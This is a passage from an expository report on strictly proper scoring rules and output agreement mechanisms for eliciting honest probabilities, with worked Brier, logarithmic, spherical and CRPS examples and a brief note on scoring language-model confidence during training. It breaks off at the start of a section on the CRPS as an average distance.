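# Strictly proper scoring rules and output agreement: eliciting truthful probabilities from people and AI models

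## The problem of getting an honest probability

Eliciting a probability means getting someone to report how likely they really think something is. The methods come from meteorology. Economists now use them to measure beliefs, and public forecasting tournaments such as Metaculus use them to score entrants (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The usual method is to reward the person, in money or points, according to a formula they know beforehand. The hard part is finding a formula that gives them no reason to report a number other than their real one.

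How to get an honest probability from someone depends on whether anyone will learn the answer. Suppose a weather service asks a forecaster for the probability that it will rain tomorrow. By tomorrow night the service will know whether it rained and can compare her probability with the outcome. Now suppose a university suspects that a machine wrote a student's essay, and asks two readers separately how probable that is. The student may never say, and there may be no test that settles it. The university can then only compare the two readers' probabilities with each other.

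The service can reward the forecaster with a scoring rule, a formula that gives a reward for a reported probability once the outcome is known. It needs another method for the readers, whose answers it can't check against an outcome. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, call this information elicitation without verification and study one popular approach, the output agreement mechanism. Two people answer the same query separately, and each earns more the closer the two answers are. The query need not be about a probability. In one of their examples, two people transcribe the same thirty seconds of speech, and each earns a fixed sum minus the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other.

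The transcription job also shows that "uncheckable" often means too expensive to check. Somebody could check a transcript by listening carefully to the clip again, but that is the same work the employer wanted to pay for. So the same question can be checkable or uncheckable, depending on what the person asking can afford.

### Belief, report and reward

The forecaster's *belief* is the probability she privately assigns to rain, say 70%. Her *report* is the number she submits, which could be 70%, or 90% if she wants to sound decisive. Her *reward* is what she receives for the report, for instance 70 cents if she reported 70% and it rained.

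A simple rule based on that last payment is to pay her, in dollars, whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This rewards confidence in the right direction, but it also gives her a reason to exaggerate. Her *expected score* is the average score she foresees, weighted by her own probabilities. If she believes the probability is 70% and reports 70%, she expects 70 cents with probability 0.7 and 30 cents with probability 0.3, an average of 58 cents. If she reports 100%, she expects a dollar with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, an average of 70 cents, so she expects to earn more by claiming certainty than by reporting what she believes.

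The Brier score does better because an honest report has the highest expected score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. Reporting 90% gives −0.25, and reporting 100% gives −0.30. Reporting less than 70% also lowers her expected score.

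*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the requirement in general form. S(P, Q) is the expected score of someone who believes the distribution Q but reports P. The rule is *proper* if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that reporting one's belief gives the highest expected score. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other report has a lower expected score.

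A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper may give people no reason to be honest. A flat fee of ten dollars per forecast is proper, because an honest forecast earns as much as any other, but a number picked at random earns the same ten dollars. Waggoner and Chen make the same point about questionnaires. When rewards are equal, people may well tick the first box every time, since that may be easier than finding the truthful answer. If strict incentives were unnecessary, one could just ask people to be truthful and pay everyone the same.

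Papers differ on the sign of the score. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward to maximise, as this report does, while Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent work, treat it as a penalty to minimise. The theory is the same either way, except that the inequality is reversed.

### Signals, equilibrium and common knowledge

Unlike the forecaster, each essay reader has to think about the other when working out her best report, because her reward depends on what the other writes. We therefore need a few more terms to describe their case.

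Two readers, Ruth and Daniel, both know that machines wrote 30 of the 100 essays in a pile and students wrote the rest. Before they open an essay from the pile, their *prior* probability that a machine wrote it is 30%. A *signal* is the private information that a participant has observed. Ruth looks up the essay's references and finds that one of the books does not exist, which is her signal. Her *posterior* probability is what she believes after taking the signal into account. If 18 of the 30 machine-written essays cite an invented book and only 2 of the 70 student essays do, then machines wrote 18 of the 20 essays that cite one, and her posterior is 90%. If every book had been real, her posterior would have been 15%, because machines wrote 12 of the other 80 essays.

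Waggoner and Chen formalise this with a model that economists use widely. It has a finite list of possible states of the world, each of which specifies every relevant fact. A participant's knowledge is a partition of that list into groups, where she can tell the groups apart but not the states within a group. Her signal is the group that contains the true state. Ruth's partition has two groups, essays with an invented book and essays without one. Daniel never checks references, so if he notices nothing else useful, his partition has a single group and his posterior stays at 30%.

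*Common knowledge* is what all participants know, know that the others know, and so on without end. Waggoner and Chen give the example of two people who label pictures. If both can tell dogs from everything else, it is common knowledge between them whether a picture has a dog in it. If one of them cannot recognise a dachshund, it is not common knowledge whether the dog is a dachshund, however certain the other is. Formally, common knowledge is the finest partition of the states that is coarser than each participant's own. For Ruth and Daniel, only the 30% is common knowledge. The fact that the book is invented would not be common knowledge even if Daniel had looked it up too, as long as Ruth could not tell that he had.

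A *strategy* is a plan that fixes what to report for each signal one might get. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. If the university pays Ruth and Daniel for how close their reports are to each other, it is an equilibrium for both to write 30% whatever they notice, because either of them would end up further from the other by changing alone. Ruth thinks the essay is 90% likely to be a machine's work, but she still does best to write 30%. It is hard to call her dishonest in any interesting sense, since the university is paying her to predict what Daniel will write.

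### Three things called truthful

The literature uses "truthful", "honest" and "accurate" for at least three properties of a report, and they come apart.

A reported probability can be honest in the sense that it equals the reporter's belief. Strictly proper rules secure this kind of honesty, and Waggoner and Chen call a participant truthful when she answers according to her own posterior. The subject began with a complaint that forecasters were not reporting what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who responded to a grading system by "hedging" or "playing the system". They ended up forecasting something other than what they thought would happen, because it was often easier to analyse how a forecast would affect the grade than to analyse the weather.

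A forecaster's reports may also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Brier compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with what followed. When the forecast probability was below 20%, it rained in 7% of cases, which is consistent with the forecasts. When it was 80% or more, it rained in only half the cases. These figures are not evidence of lying, since the forecaster may have believed every number. Brier's advice was to adjust the scale.

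A report may also be close to the fact, with a high probability on days when it rains and a low one on days when it doesn't. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better and the score for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. (With the sign reversed and the doubling removed, these scores are −0.21 and about −0.095.) The constant forecast matches the frequency of rain but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery call the missing quality sharpness, the concentration of the forecast on few outcomes, and they describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

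A constant forecast can also be calibrated without being honest. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster writes 30% every day, even when she can see a storm coming in. She will look calibrated over the year, but she misreports her belief whenever it differs from 30%.

When the outcome is known, a strictly proper scoring rule connects a person's report, her belief and the fact, because it scores the report against the outcome. Someone who wants a higher score has a reason to report what she believes and to make her beliefs more accurate. Output agreement instead pays people when their reports match, whatever the fact is. Two readers who share the same mistaken idea about how machines write will agree with each other and be paid.

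### What both methods assume

Both methods assume that the reporter has a belief and that she chooses the report that maximises her expected reward, but either assumption can be false.

Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, notes that proper scoring rules implicitly assume risk neutrality, which means valuing a gamble at its average payout. Someone who prefers a sure 40 dollars to an even chance of 100 is not risk neutral, and a strictly proper rule that pays in dollars can give such a person a reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. The theory's assumptions about people can also fail in a helpful way, because people sometimes do what they are asked without any incentive. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in a letter about his early work on paying for forecasts (McCarthy, 1981), guessed that this is why society often works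 better than the theory would predict.

The first part, that there is a belief to report, leaves out how the belief was formed. McCarthy's letter describes a client who buys advice from a weatherman. The payment must first get the weatherman to state his actual subjective probabilities. But the weatherman can also run experiments at his own expense, and the client wants him to run the ones the client would have chosen at those costs. A strictly proper payment can be too small to make even a simple observation worth the effort. McCarthy's solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiment.

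Output agreement also requires each participant to have a belief about what the other will report, as well as one about the question. In Waggoner and Chen's model, the participants share a prior and know how each other's information is structured, but not which signal the other received. These assumptions are standard in game theory, but they are strong ones to make about two strangers.

### A short history

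Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, as the first to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. In September 1951 the statistician I. J. Good lectured to the Royal Statistical Society on a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. The lecture became the 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good 1992), the usual reference for the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. The name came later, apparently from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. In 1971 Leonard Savage based the theory of subjective probability on proper scoring rules, and Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* generalised McCarthy's description of which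 rules are proper. Gneiting and Raftery, whose 2005 report became a much-cited article in 2007, extended that description to outcomes of almost any kind, with each proper rule corresponding to a convex function.

Output agreement began with the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). A server paired strangers at random, showed both the same image and gave them points once they had typed the same word. Players had no instruction to describe the image, but doing so was the easiest way to match because they could not communicate and had nothing else in common. In four months of 2003, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Ten years later, Waggoner and Chen asked what knowledge such a game collects when the players think strategically. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" in case the partner knows less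 about birds. They proved that the mechanism has a strict equilibrium in which both players answer from their common knowledge, meaning that either player would do worse by changing strategy alone.

The reporter can also be a language model, a program that generates text. A user can ask it a question and tell it to include the probability that its answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many outputs, a person or another program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. If a scoring rule sets the reward, training makes high-scoring probabilities more common, whether or not the model has anything that should be called a belief.

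## Building a scoring rule for questions with a fixed list of answers

The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. When a question has a fixed list of answers, such as rain or no rain, or the five candidates in an election, one theorem describes all of these rules. It also shows how to build a scoring rule from any curve that bends upwards.

### The definition for a finite list

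Number the answers from 1 to m. A report is a list of probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₘ) that add up to 1, and the reporter's belief is another such list, q. A scoring rule fixes a reward S(p, i) for every report p and every answer i that might turn out to be true. Someone who believes q and reports p has the expected score

S(p, q) = q₁S(p, 1) + … + qₘS(p, m).

As before, S is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. A yes-or-no question needs only one number, so p and q each denote the probability of yes. S(p, 1) is then the reward if the answer is yes, and S(p, 0) is the reward if it is no.

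If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p, her expected Brier score is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which equals −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The first term does not depend on her report. The second is zero if she reports her belief and negative otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper for yes-or-no questions. If she believes the chance is 0.7, as in the earlier example, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers her expected score only from −0.21 to −0.22.

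The *linear score*, the rule from the earlier example, equals the probability given to what happened. Her expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). For a belief of 0.7, this is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when she reports 1. If she thought rain less likely than not, her best report would be 0. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out the same flaw in the mean absolute error, a common measure in machine learning that averages the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For a yes-or-no question, that difference is 1 minus the linear score. If the difference is squared, her best report is her true belief.

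### Changes that keep a rule proper, and changes that don't

Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if you can turn one into the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. Neither step changes which report is best. A weather service can therefore pay ten dollars minus ten times the squared gap, so that the forecaster always gets between zero and ten dollars.

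This is also why people can use either Brier's original scale, which adds up the squared gaps for all the answers, or the half-size version for yes-or-no questions. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, attributes the difference to tradition and cosmetic preference, and also shows that an average of proper scores over many forecasts is still proper.

Multiplying the score by a number that depends on the outcome can make a forecaster's best report differ from her belief. Suppose the service cares more about rainy days and counts the Brier score double when it rains. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, rain now has a weight of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and dry weather a weight of 0.3, so her best report is 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. In general, the best report is found by multiplying the believed probability of each outcome by that outcome's weight, then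 rescaling the results to add up to 1. Brehmer and Gneiting take this result from earlier work.

Skill scores can also reward misreporting. A skill score measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. The divisor depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The effect may be small in practice. For the Brier skill score, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

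### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The central theorem goes back to McCarthy and Savage, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of it. A rule is proper exactly when one can write it as

S(p, i) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′ᵢ(p)

for some convex function G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and *strictly convex* if that line runs above the graph everywhere between the two points. G′(p) is a list of slopes, one for each answer, and G′(p)·p means multiplying each slope by the matching probability and adding up the results. The slopes have to belong to a straight line (a flat plane, if there are more answers) that touches the graph at p and never rises above it. Where the graph is smooth, this is the ordinary tangent. At a corner several lines qualify,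 and any of them will do.

The theorem covers rules whose rewards are finite, except that a rule may impose an infinite loss when an outcome occurs that the report assigned probability zero.

For a yes-or-no question, all of this fits in a drawing. Put the probability of yes on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and draw a convex curve G that sags like a hanging chain. To find the rewards for a report p, draw the tangent to the curve at p. Its height at the right-hand edge is the reward if the answer is yes, and its height at the left-hand edge is the reward if the answer is no. In symbols,

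S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

The yes-or-no Brier score comes from the curve G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. At p = 0.7, the curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4. The tangent at that point reaches −0.09 at p = 1, which is the Brier score of a 70% forecast when it rains, and −0.49 at p = 0, which is the score when it stays dry. Raising the forecast increases the tangent's slope, which raises the score for rain and lowers the score for dry weather.

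The expected score is also a height on the same tangent. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, her expected score is q times the right-hand height plus 1 − q times the left-hand height, which on a straight line equals the height at q. Suppose she believes 0.7 but reports 0.8. The tangent drawn at 0.8 touches the curve at a height of −0.16 and has slope 0.6, so her expected score is its height at 0.7, which is −0.22. If she reported 0.7, her expected score would be the height of the curve there, −0.21. A convex curve is never below its tangents, so no other report can give her a higher expected score. The gap between the curve and the tangent, here 0.01, is the *divergence*, the expected score she loses by reporting p while believing q.

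With three answers, the curve becomes a bowl over a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in each answer. *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* expresses the score as the height, at the correct answer's corner, of the plane tangent to the bowl at the reported probabilities.

### The proof in both directions

Suppose that a rule has the form in the theorem. Weighting the rewards by the belief q gives

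S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p).

This is the height at q of the plane that touches G at p. The plane never rises above G, so S(p, q) ≤ G(q). An honest report has an expected score of exactly G(q), so the rule is proper. If G is strictly convex, the plane touches the graph only at p. If it also touched at another point q, the graph halfway between them would lie below the line joining the two points of contact, and so below the plane, which is impossible. Every report other than the belief therefore has a lower expected score.

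Any proper rule S also gives a convex function G(q) = S(q, q), which is the expected score of an honest reporter with belief q. For a fixed report p, S(p, q) is a sum of fixed rewards weighted by the probabilities in q, so its graph as q varies is a straight line (or flat plane). Because the rule is proper, G(q) is the height of the highest of these lines at q. The line that meets G at a point between two others is at or below G at both ends, so G at the middle point cannot be above the straight line that joins its values at the ends.

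The line for the report p touches G at p and never rises above it, so its coefficients S(p, 1), …, S(p, m) can serve as the slopes G′(p). With that choice, G′(p)·p equals S(p, p), which is G(p), so the first two terms of the formula cancel and leave S(p, i), as the theorem requires. If the rule is strictly proper, G is also strictly convex. Otherwise G would be linear between two different beliefs, and the line for a report between them would touch G at both. Someone with either belief could then give that report and expect the same score as for a truthful one.

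A scoring rule can fail to be proper even if its honest expected score is strictly convex. Under the linear score, an honest forecaster expects p² + (1 − p)², which is strictly convex and, as Brehmer and Gneiting note, essentially the same curve as for the Brier score. But the lines that give the linear score's expected value for each report are not tangent to this curve. At 0.7 the curve has slope 0.8, while the line for a report of 0.7 has slope 0.4 and cuts through the curve. Lines for other reports pass above the curve at 0.7, such as the line for a report of 1, which is at 0.70 where the curve is at 0.58.

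### The Brier, logarithmic, spherical and zero-one scores

For the Brier score with any number of answers, take G(p) = p₁² + … + pₘ² − 1. The slope for answer i is 2pᵢ, and G′(p)·p is twice the sum of the squares. The formula gives

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₘ²) − 1,

which is minus the sum of the squared gaps between report and outcome, if the true answer counts as 1 and the others as 0. The divergence is the sum of the squared differences pⱼ − qⱼ. (Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report at one point prints the two-answer curve as 2p(1 − p). That curve bulges upwards, and the correct one is −2p(1 − p).)

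For the logarithmic score, take G(p) = p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ. The slope for answer i is ln pᵢ + 1, and G′(p)·p is G(p) + 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The other terms cancel, leaving S(p, i) = ln pᵢ. The divergence is the sum of qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 has an expected score of −0.611 if she reports 0.7 and −0.639 if she reports 0.8. If she reports 1, her expected score is minus infinity, because she thinks there is a 30% chance that it stays dry.

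The *spherical score* treats the report as an arrow whose coordinates are the probabilities, and G(p) is the arrow's length, ‖p‖ = √(p₁² + … + pₘ²). The slope for answer i is pᵢ/‖p‖, and G′(p)·p equals ‖p‖, which cancels G(p) in the formula and leaves S(p, i) = pᵢ/‖p‖. Dividing by the length gives every arrow a length of 1, so its tip lies on a sphere, which gives the score its name. The divergence is ‖q‖ − p·q/‖p‖, which equals ‖q‖(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the belief q and the report p. (The 2005 report interchanges p and q in the second term of the divergence.) With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.762 for an honest report, 0.752 for a report of 0.8 and 0.700 for a report of 1.

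The *zero-one score* is 1 if the report's most probable answer is the one that happens and 0 otherwise, with the point split in case of a tie. Its average over many cases is the success rate, as in "this classifier is right 90% of the time". A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7, and no report can beat that. But reporting 0.51 or 1 also gives her an expected score of 0.7, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Its G is the largest of the probabilities, which for a yes-or-no question is a V with its point at one half. The V is convex, but each arm is straight, so 0.7 and 0.9 share a tangent and the divergence between them is zero.

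Repairing the linear score produces the zero-one score. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to repair an improper rule, which is to work out the best report for someone with the stated belief and then pay as if she had made it. Under the linear score, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 1. So the repaired rule pays a report of 0.7 what the linear score would pay a report of 1, a dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The forecaster no longer has a reason to exaggerate, because the rule already treats her 0.7 as a 1, but she has no reason to be exact either. The repair works for any rule under which every belief has a best report.

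### A score as a collection of decisions

Reasons to prefer one strictly proper rule to another are hard to see from the curve G. For yes-or-no questions, a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish makes the choice easier to think about by breaking a score into simple decisions.

Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert has to decide whether to hire a tent. If she hires it and the evening is dry, she loses t. If she doesn't hire it and it rains, she loses 1 − t. When the probability of rain is q, hiring has an expected loss of (1 − q)t and not hiring has an expected loss of q(1 − t), so hiring is better exactly when q is greater than t. If t is 0.2, for instance, she loses four times as much when it rains and she has no tent as when she hires one and it stays dry, and she should hire the tent whenever the chance of rain is above 20%.

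Suppose the organiser acts on the forecaster's report and charges the forecaster whatever the organiser loses. The forecaster then has no reason to mislead the organiser, but also no reason to be precise, because with t = 0.2 any report above 20% leads to the same decision to get a tent. A charge based on one threshold is therefore proper but not strictly proper. At t = 0.5 it amounts to the zero-one score.

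Schervish's theorem is that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no question is a weighted total of such charges over all thresholds between 0 and 1, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every stretch of thresholds, however short, has some weight. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this to how a Fourier transform breaks a signal into simple waves.

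The theorem also gives the cost of a misreport. If the forecaster believes 0.7 and reports 0.8, she misleads only the organisers whose thresholds are between 0.7 and 0.8, who hire a tent when they shouldn't. An organiser with threshold t in that range loses t − 0.7 on average by doing so. Writing w(t) for the weight on threshold t, the divergence for a report p above the belief q is

d(p, q) = ∫ w(t)(t − q) dt, taken from q to p.

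The yes-or-no Brier score has the constant weight w(t) = 2, and the integral is (p − q)², or 0.01 in this case. The logarithmic score has the weight w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), and the integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or about 0.028. In general the weight is the curvature of G, its second derivative G″. (The 2005 report has a minus sign here that should not be there.)

So the Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, as you might if you didn't know who would use the forecast. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) concludes that the logarithmic score is more sensitive to rare decisions with serious consequences, which may be desirable when one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

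Splitting a score into penalties at separate thresholds also has a practical use. The report affects the penalty at threshold t only through whether the report is at least t. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to evaluate a classifier whose probabilities are hidden. The evaluator can form an unbiased estimate of the classifier's average score by asking only whether each probability reaches some threshold.

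### Choosing between strictly proper rules

A forecaster maximizes her expected score under every strictly proper rule by reporting her exact belief. The rules penalize a given error by different amounts, so they can rank forecasters differently when all of them are somewhat wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data does not remove these disagreements.

A contest in forecasting solar flares shows how this can happen. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared four sets of day-ahead probabilities for 2016 and 2017. With scores signed so that higher is better, the Korean space weather agency's forecasts had an average Brier score of −0.184, ahead of Trinity College Dublin's at −0.193. Under the logarithmic score, Dublin averaged −0.587 and the Korean agency averaged minus infinity, because at least one Korean forecast gave probability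 zero to what then happened. A single such forecast makes the average minus infinity, however good the others are.

The table gives the expected loss from various reports when the belief is 70%.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
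| 100% | 0.090 | infinite | 0.062 |

Comparisons down a column are more informative than comparisons across a row, because tripling a Brier score changes the losses but not the incentives. Reporting 99% instead of 80% multiplies the loss by about 8 under the Brier score, about 28 under the logarithmic score and only 6 under the spherical score. The Brier penalty is the same for 60% and 80%, while the logarithmic penalty is larger for 80%, the overconfident report.

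Under all three rules, a small misreport lowers the expected score very little. The expected loss is about ½G″(q)(p − q)², so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. If the weather service pays ten dollars minus ten times the squared gap, a forecaster who misreports by ten percentage points loses ten cents on average. The service can increase this loss by scaling up the payments or by putting more weight on thresholds in the range it cares about. But if the maximum payment is fixed, making the loss steeper in one range makes it flatter in another.

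#### Bounded or unbounded losses

The Nobel-winning economist Reinhard Selten thought the infinite loss disqualified the logarithmic score. In a 1998 passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he objected that the score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. He also objected that it gives too much weight to small differences between small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses 0.000081 under the Brier score and about 0.014 under the logarithmic score, more than 170 times as much. For someone who believes 70% and reports 80%, the ratio is less than 3.

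Whether this is a fault depends on what the probabilities are for. Suppose a gambler divides all her money among the possible answers in proportion to her probabilities, and bets whatever she has again after each round. Each round multiplies her wealth by the probability she gave to the winning answer, times the odds. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows by her logarithmic score plus a term that her report doesn't affect. If she ever puts nothing on the winner, she loses everything and can't bet again, so an infinite loss is correct for her. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this standard to compare ways of combining several forecasts, and also checks Schervish's representation on the same simulated bets. For a plain average of the forecasts, the betting and the weighted sum of decision losses both gave a shortfall of 0.0891 bits per round against an ideal forecaster.

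A probability of 0.1% may make little difference to a weather service deciding whether to warn cyclists. The service also can't collect the infinite payment that the logarithmic score can require. It could keep that score and refuse reports outside the range from 1% to 99%, but then a forecaster who believes 99.9% has to report 99%, and the service can't tell her from someone who believes 99%. The Brier and spherical scores don't need this restriction because their losses are bounded. Bounded losses also matter in training a language model, where one confident mistake could otherwise outweigh many good answers.

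#### Whether the other answers count

A rule is *local* if the reward depends only on the probability given to the answer that happened. The logarithmic score is local, but the Brier score isn't when there are three or more answers. Suppose candidate A wins an election. One forecaster gave candidates A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another gave them 55%, 22.5% and 22.5%. The first forecaster put more probability on the winner, but under the Brier score for several answers she scores lower (−0.32 against −0.30) because she put all the remaining probability on one loser.

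José-Miguel Bernardo argued in 1979 that, in judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability near the true value should count. He also showed that, under regularity conditions, every proper rule that is local in this sense is a multiple of the logarithmic score plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery give his result for continuous quantities, but the reason is easier to see for a finite list. Suppose the reward is fᵢ(pᵢ) if answer i happens, where pᵢ is the reported probability and qᵢ is the believed one. For honesty to be best, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so q₁f₁′(q₁) = q₂f₂′(q₂), and likewise for every other pair. If probability shifts between answers 2 and 3 while q₁ stays fixed, the left side doesn't change, so the right side must be the same whatever q₂ is. Hence x·f′(x) is a constant, which is true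 only of multiples of the logarithm plus a constant. The argument needs at least three answers. With only two, every rule is trivially local, because the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) agrees with Bernardo and warns that the non-local rules it considers can lead to evaluations that give decision makers bad advice. The election example shows some of this problem, since a voter who only wanted to know how likely A was to win would have been better served by the forecaster with the lower score. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's principle debatable, and atmospheric scientists have wanted non-local rules for quantities such as temperature, so that a nearly right forecast earns some credit. For a list of unrelated answers, I see no sense of "nearly right" that would count against the logarithmic score, so the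 case for locality is stronger there.

#### Symmetry, and rules made to order

The Brier, logarithmic, spherical and zero-one scores are all symmetric, meaning that relabelling the answers makes no difference. The divergence can also be symmetric, so that reporting 0.8 with a belief of 0.7 loses as much expected score as reporting 0.7 with a belief of 0.8. Savage showed that for yes-or-no questions a symmetric divergence must be proportional to (p − q)², which essentially leaves only the Brier score.

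Robert Winkler argued in the 1990s that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately. In medicine, for example, if doctors order a cheap follow-up test whenever a patient's risk exceeds a threshold of a few per cent, the difference between a 2% and a 12% risk matters far more than the difference between 82% and 92%. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) therefore proposes evaluating medical risk models with an asymmetric weight on the thresholds.

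Building such a rule takes two short integrals. Choose, say, the weight w(t) = 6(1 − t), which is largest at low thresholds and falls to zero at 1. After a yes, the forecaster pays for all the thresholds above her report, which comes to 2(1 − p)³. After a no, she pays for all the thresholds below it, which comes to 3p² − 2p³. The rule is then

S(p, 1) = −2(1 − p)³ and S(p, 0) = −3p² + 2p³.

This rule is strictly proper because every interval of thresholds has some weight. Reporting 20% with a belief of 10% makes the expected score worse by 0.025, while reporting 90% with a belief of 80% makes it worse by 0.004. Under the Brier score, the difference is 0.01 in both cases. Unlike the service that counted rainy days double, a clinic that uses this rule can give some decisions more weight than others and still get honest reports. The rule belongs to a family that Andreas Buja and colleagues introduced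 in 2005, which also includes the Brier and logarithmic scores. The weights in this family are proportional to powers of t and 1 − t.

Often nobody knows which decisions a forecast will be used for. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold, in a graph called a Murphy curve, instead of choosing one set of weights. The area under the curve is the average Brier loss, and its height at one half is the misclassification rate. If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, the first forecaster does better under every proper rule and for every user. In the solar flare contest, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's curve was lower than the Korean agency's at every threshold. The Korean and Dublin curves must cross, because the Brier and logarithmic scores rank the two forecasts differently. Which of those two is better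 therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters to the user.

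## Scoring forecasts of quantities and ranges

A weather service may also want a forecast of tomorrow's high temperature. The forecaster's belief is then a probability distribution over temperatures. The service could divide the scale into whole degrees and use a score for a fixed list of answers, but the scores described so far ignore the order of the answers. Suppose Anna and Ben each give a 10% probability to a high of 21 degrees, which turns out to be correct. Anna puts her other 90% on 20 degrees, and Ben puts his on 10 degrees. Both get a logarithmic score of −2.30 and a Brier score for several answers of −1.62, although Anna put most of her probability only one degree from the correct answer.

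### A Brier score at every threshold

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, replaces the question about temperature with a yes-or-no question for every threshold y: will the high be y degrees or less? The forecaster answers all of these at once by giving a distribution. Its *cumulative distribution function*, F(y), is the probability that the outcome is at most y. If the outcome is x, the score is

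CRPS(F, x) = −∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 for those below it. This is the yes-or-no Brier score, added up over all thresholds.

Anna was wrong only at thresholds between 20 and 21 degrees, where she gave 90% to "no warmer than this". Her score is −0.81 × 1 = −0.81. Ben made the same error at every threshold between 10 and 21, so his score is −0.81 × 11 = −8.91. The rule penalizes a near miss less because fewer thresholds lie between the forecast and the outcome.

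The CRPS rewards honesty because the Brier score does so at each threshold. The forecaster's best report at any threshold is the probability she believes, and reporting the distribution she believes gives that probability at every threshold. If she believes G but reports F, her expected score is worse by ∫ (F(y) − G(y))² dy than if she had reported G. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

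The service can also give some thresholds more weight than others. If it only cares about dangerous heat, it can count only thresholds above 35 degrees. Unlike counting the Brier score double on rainy days, this doesn't make the forecaster exaggerate, because the weights don't depend on the outcome. But she has no reason to be careful about her probabilities for thresholds below 35 degrees.

For a short ordered scale, a sum replaces the integral, and the result is the *ranked probability score*. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the manual for the scoringrules software package, gives an example with three ordered categories, of which the third occurs. A forecast that puts all its probability on the second category gets the same multi-category Brier score as one that puts it all on the first, but their ranked probability scores are −1 and −2 respectively.

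### The same score as an average distance

The CRPS has a second form that is often easier to use:

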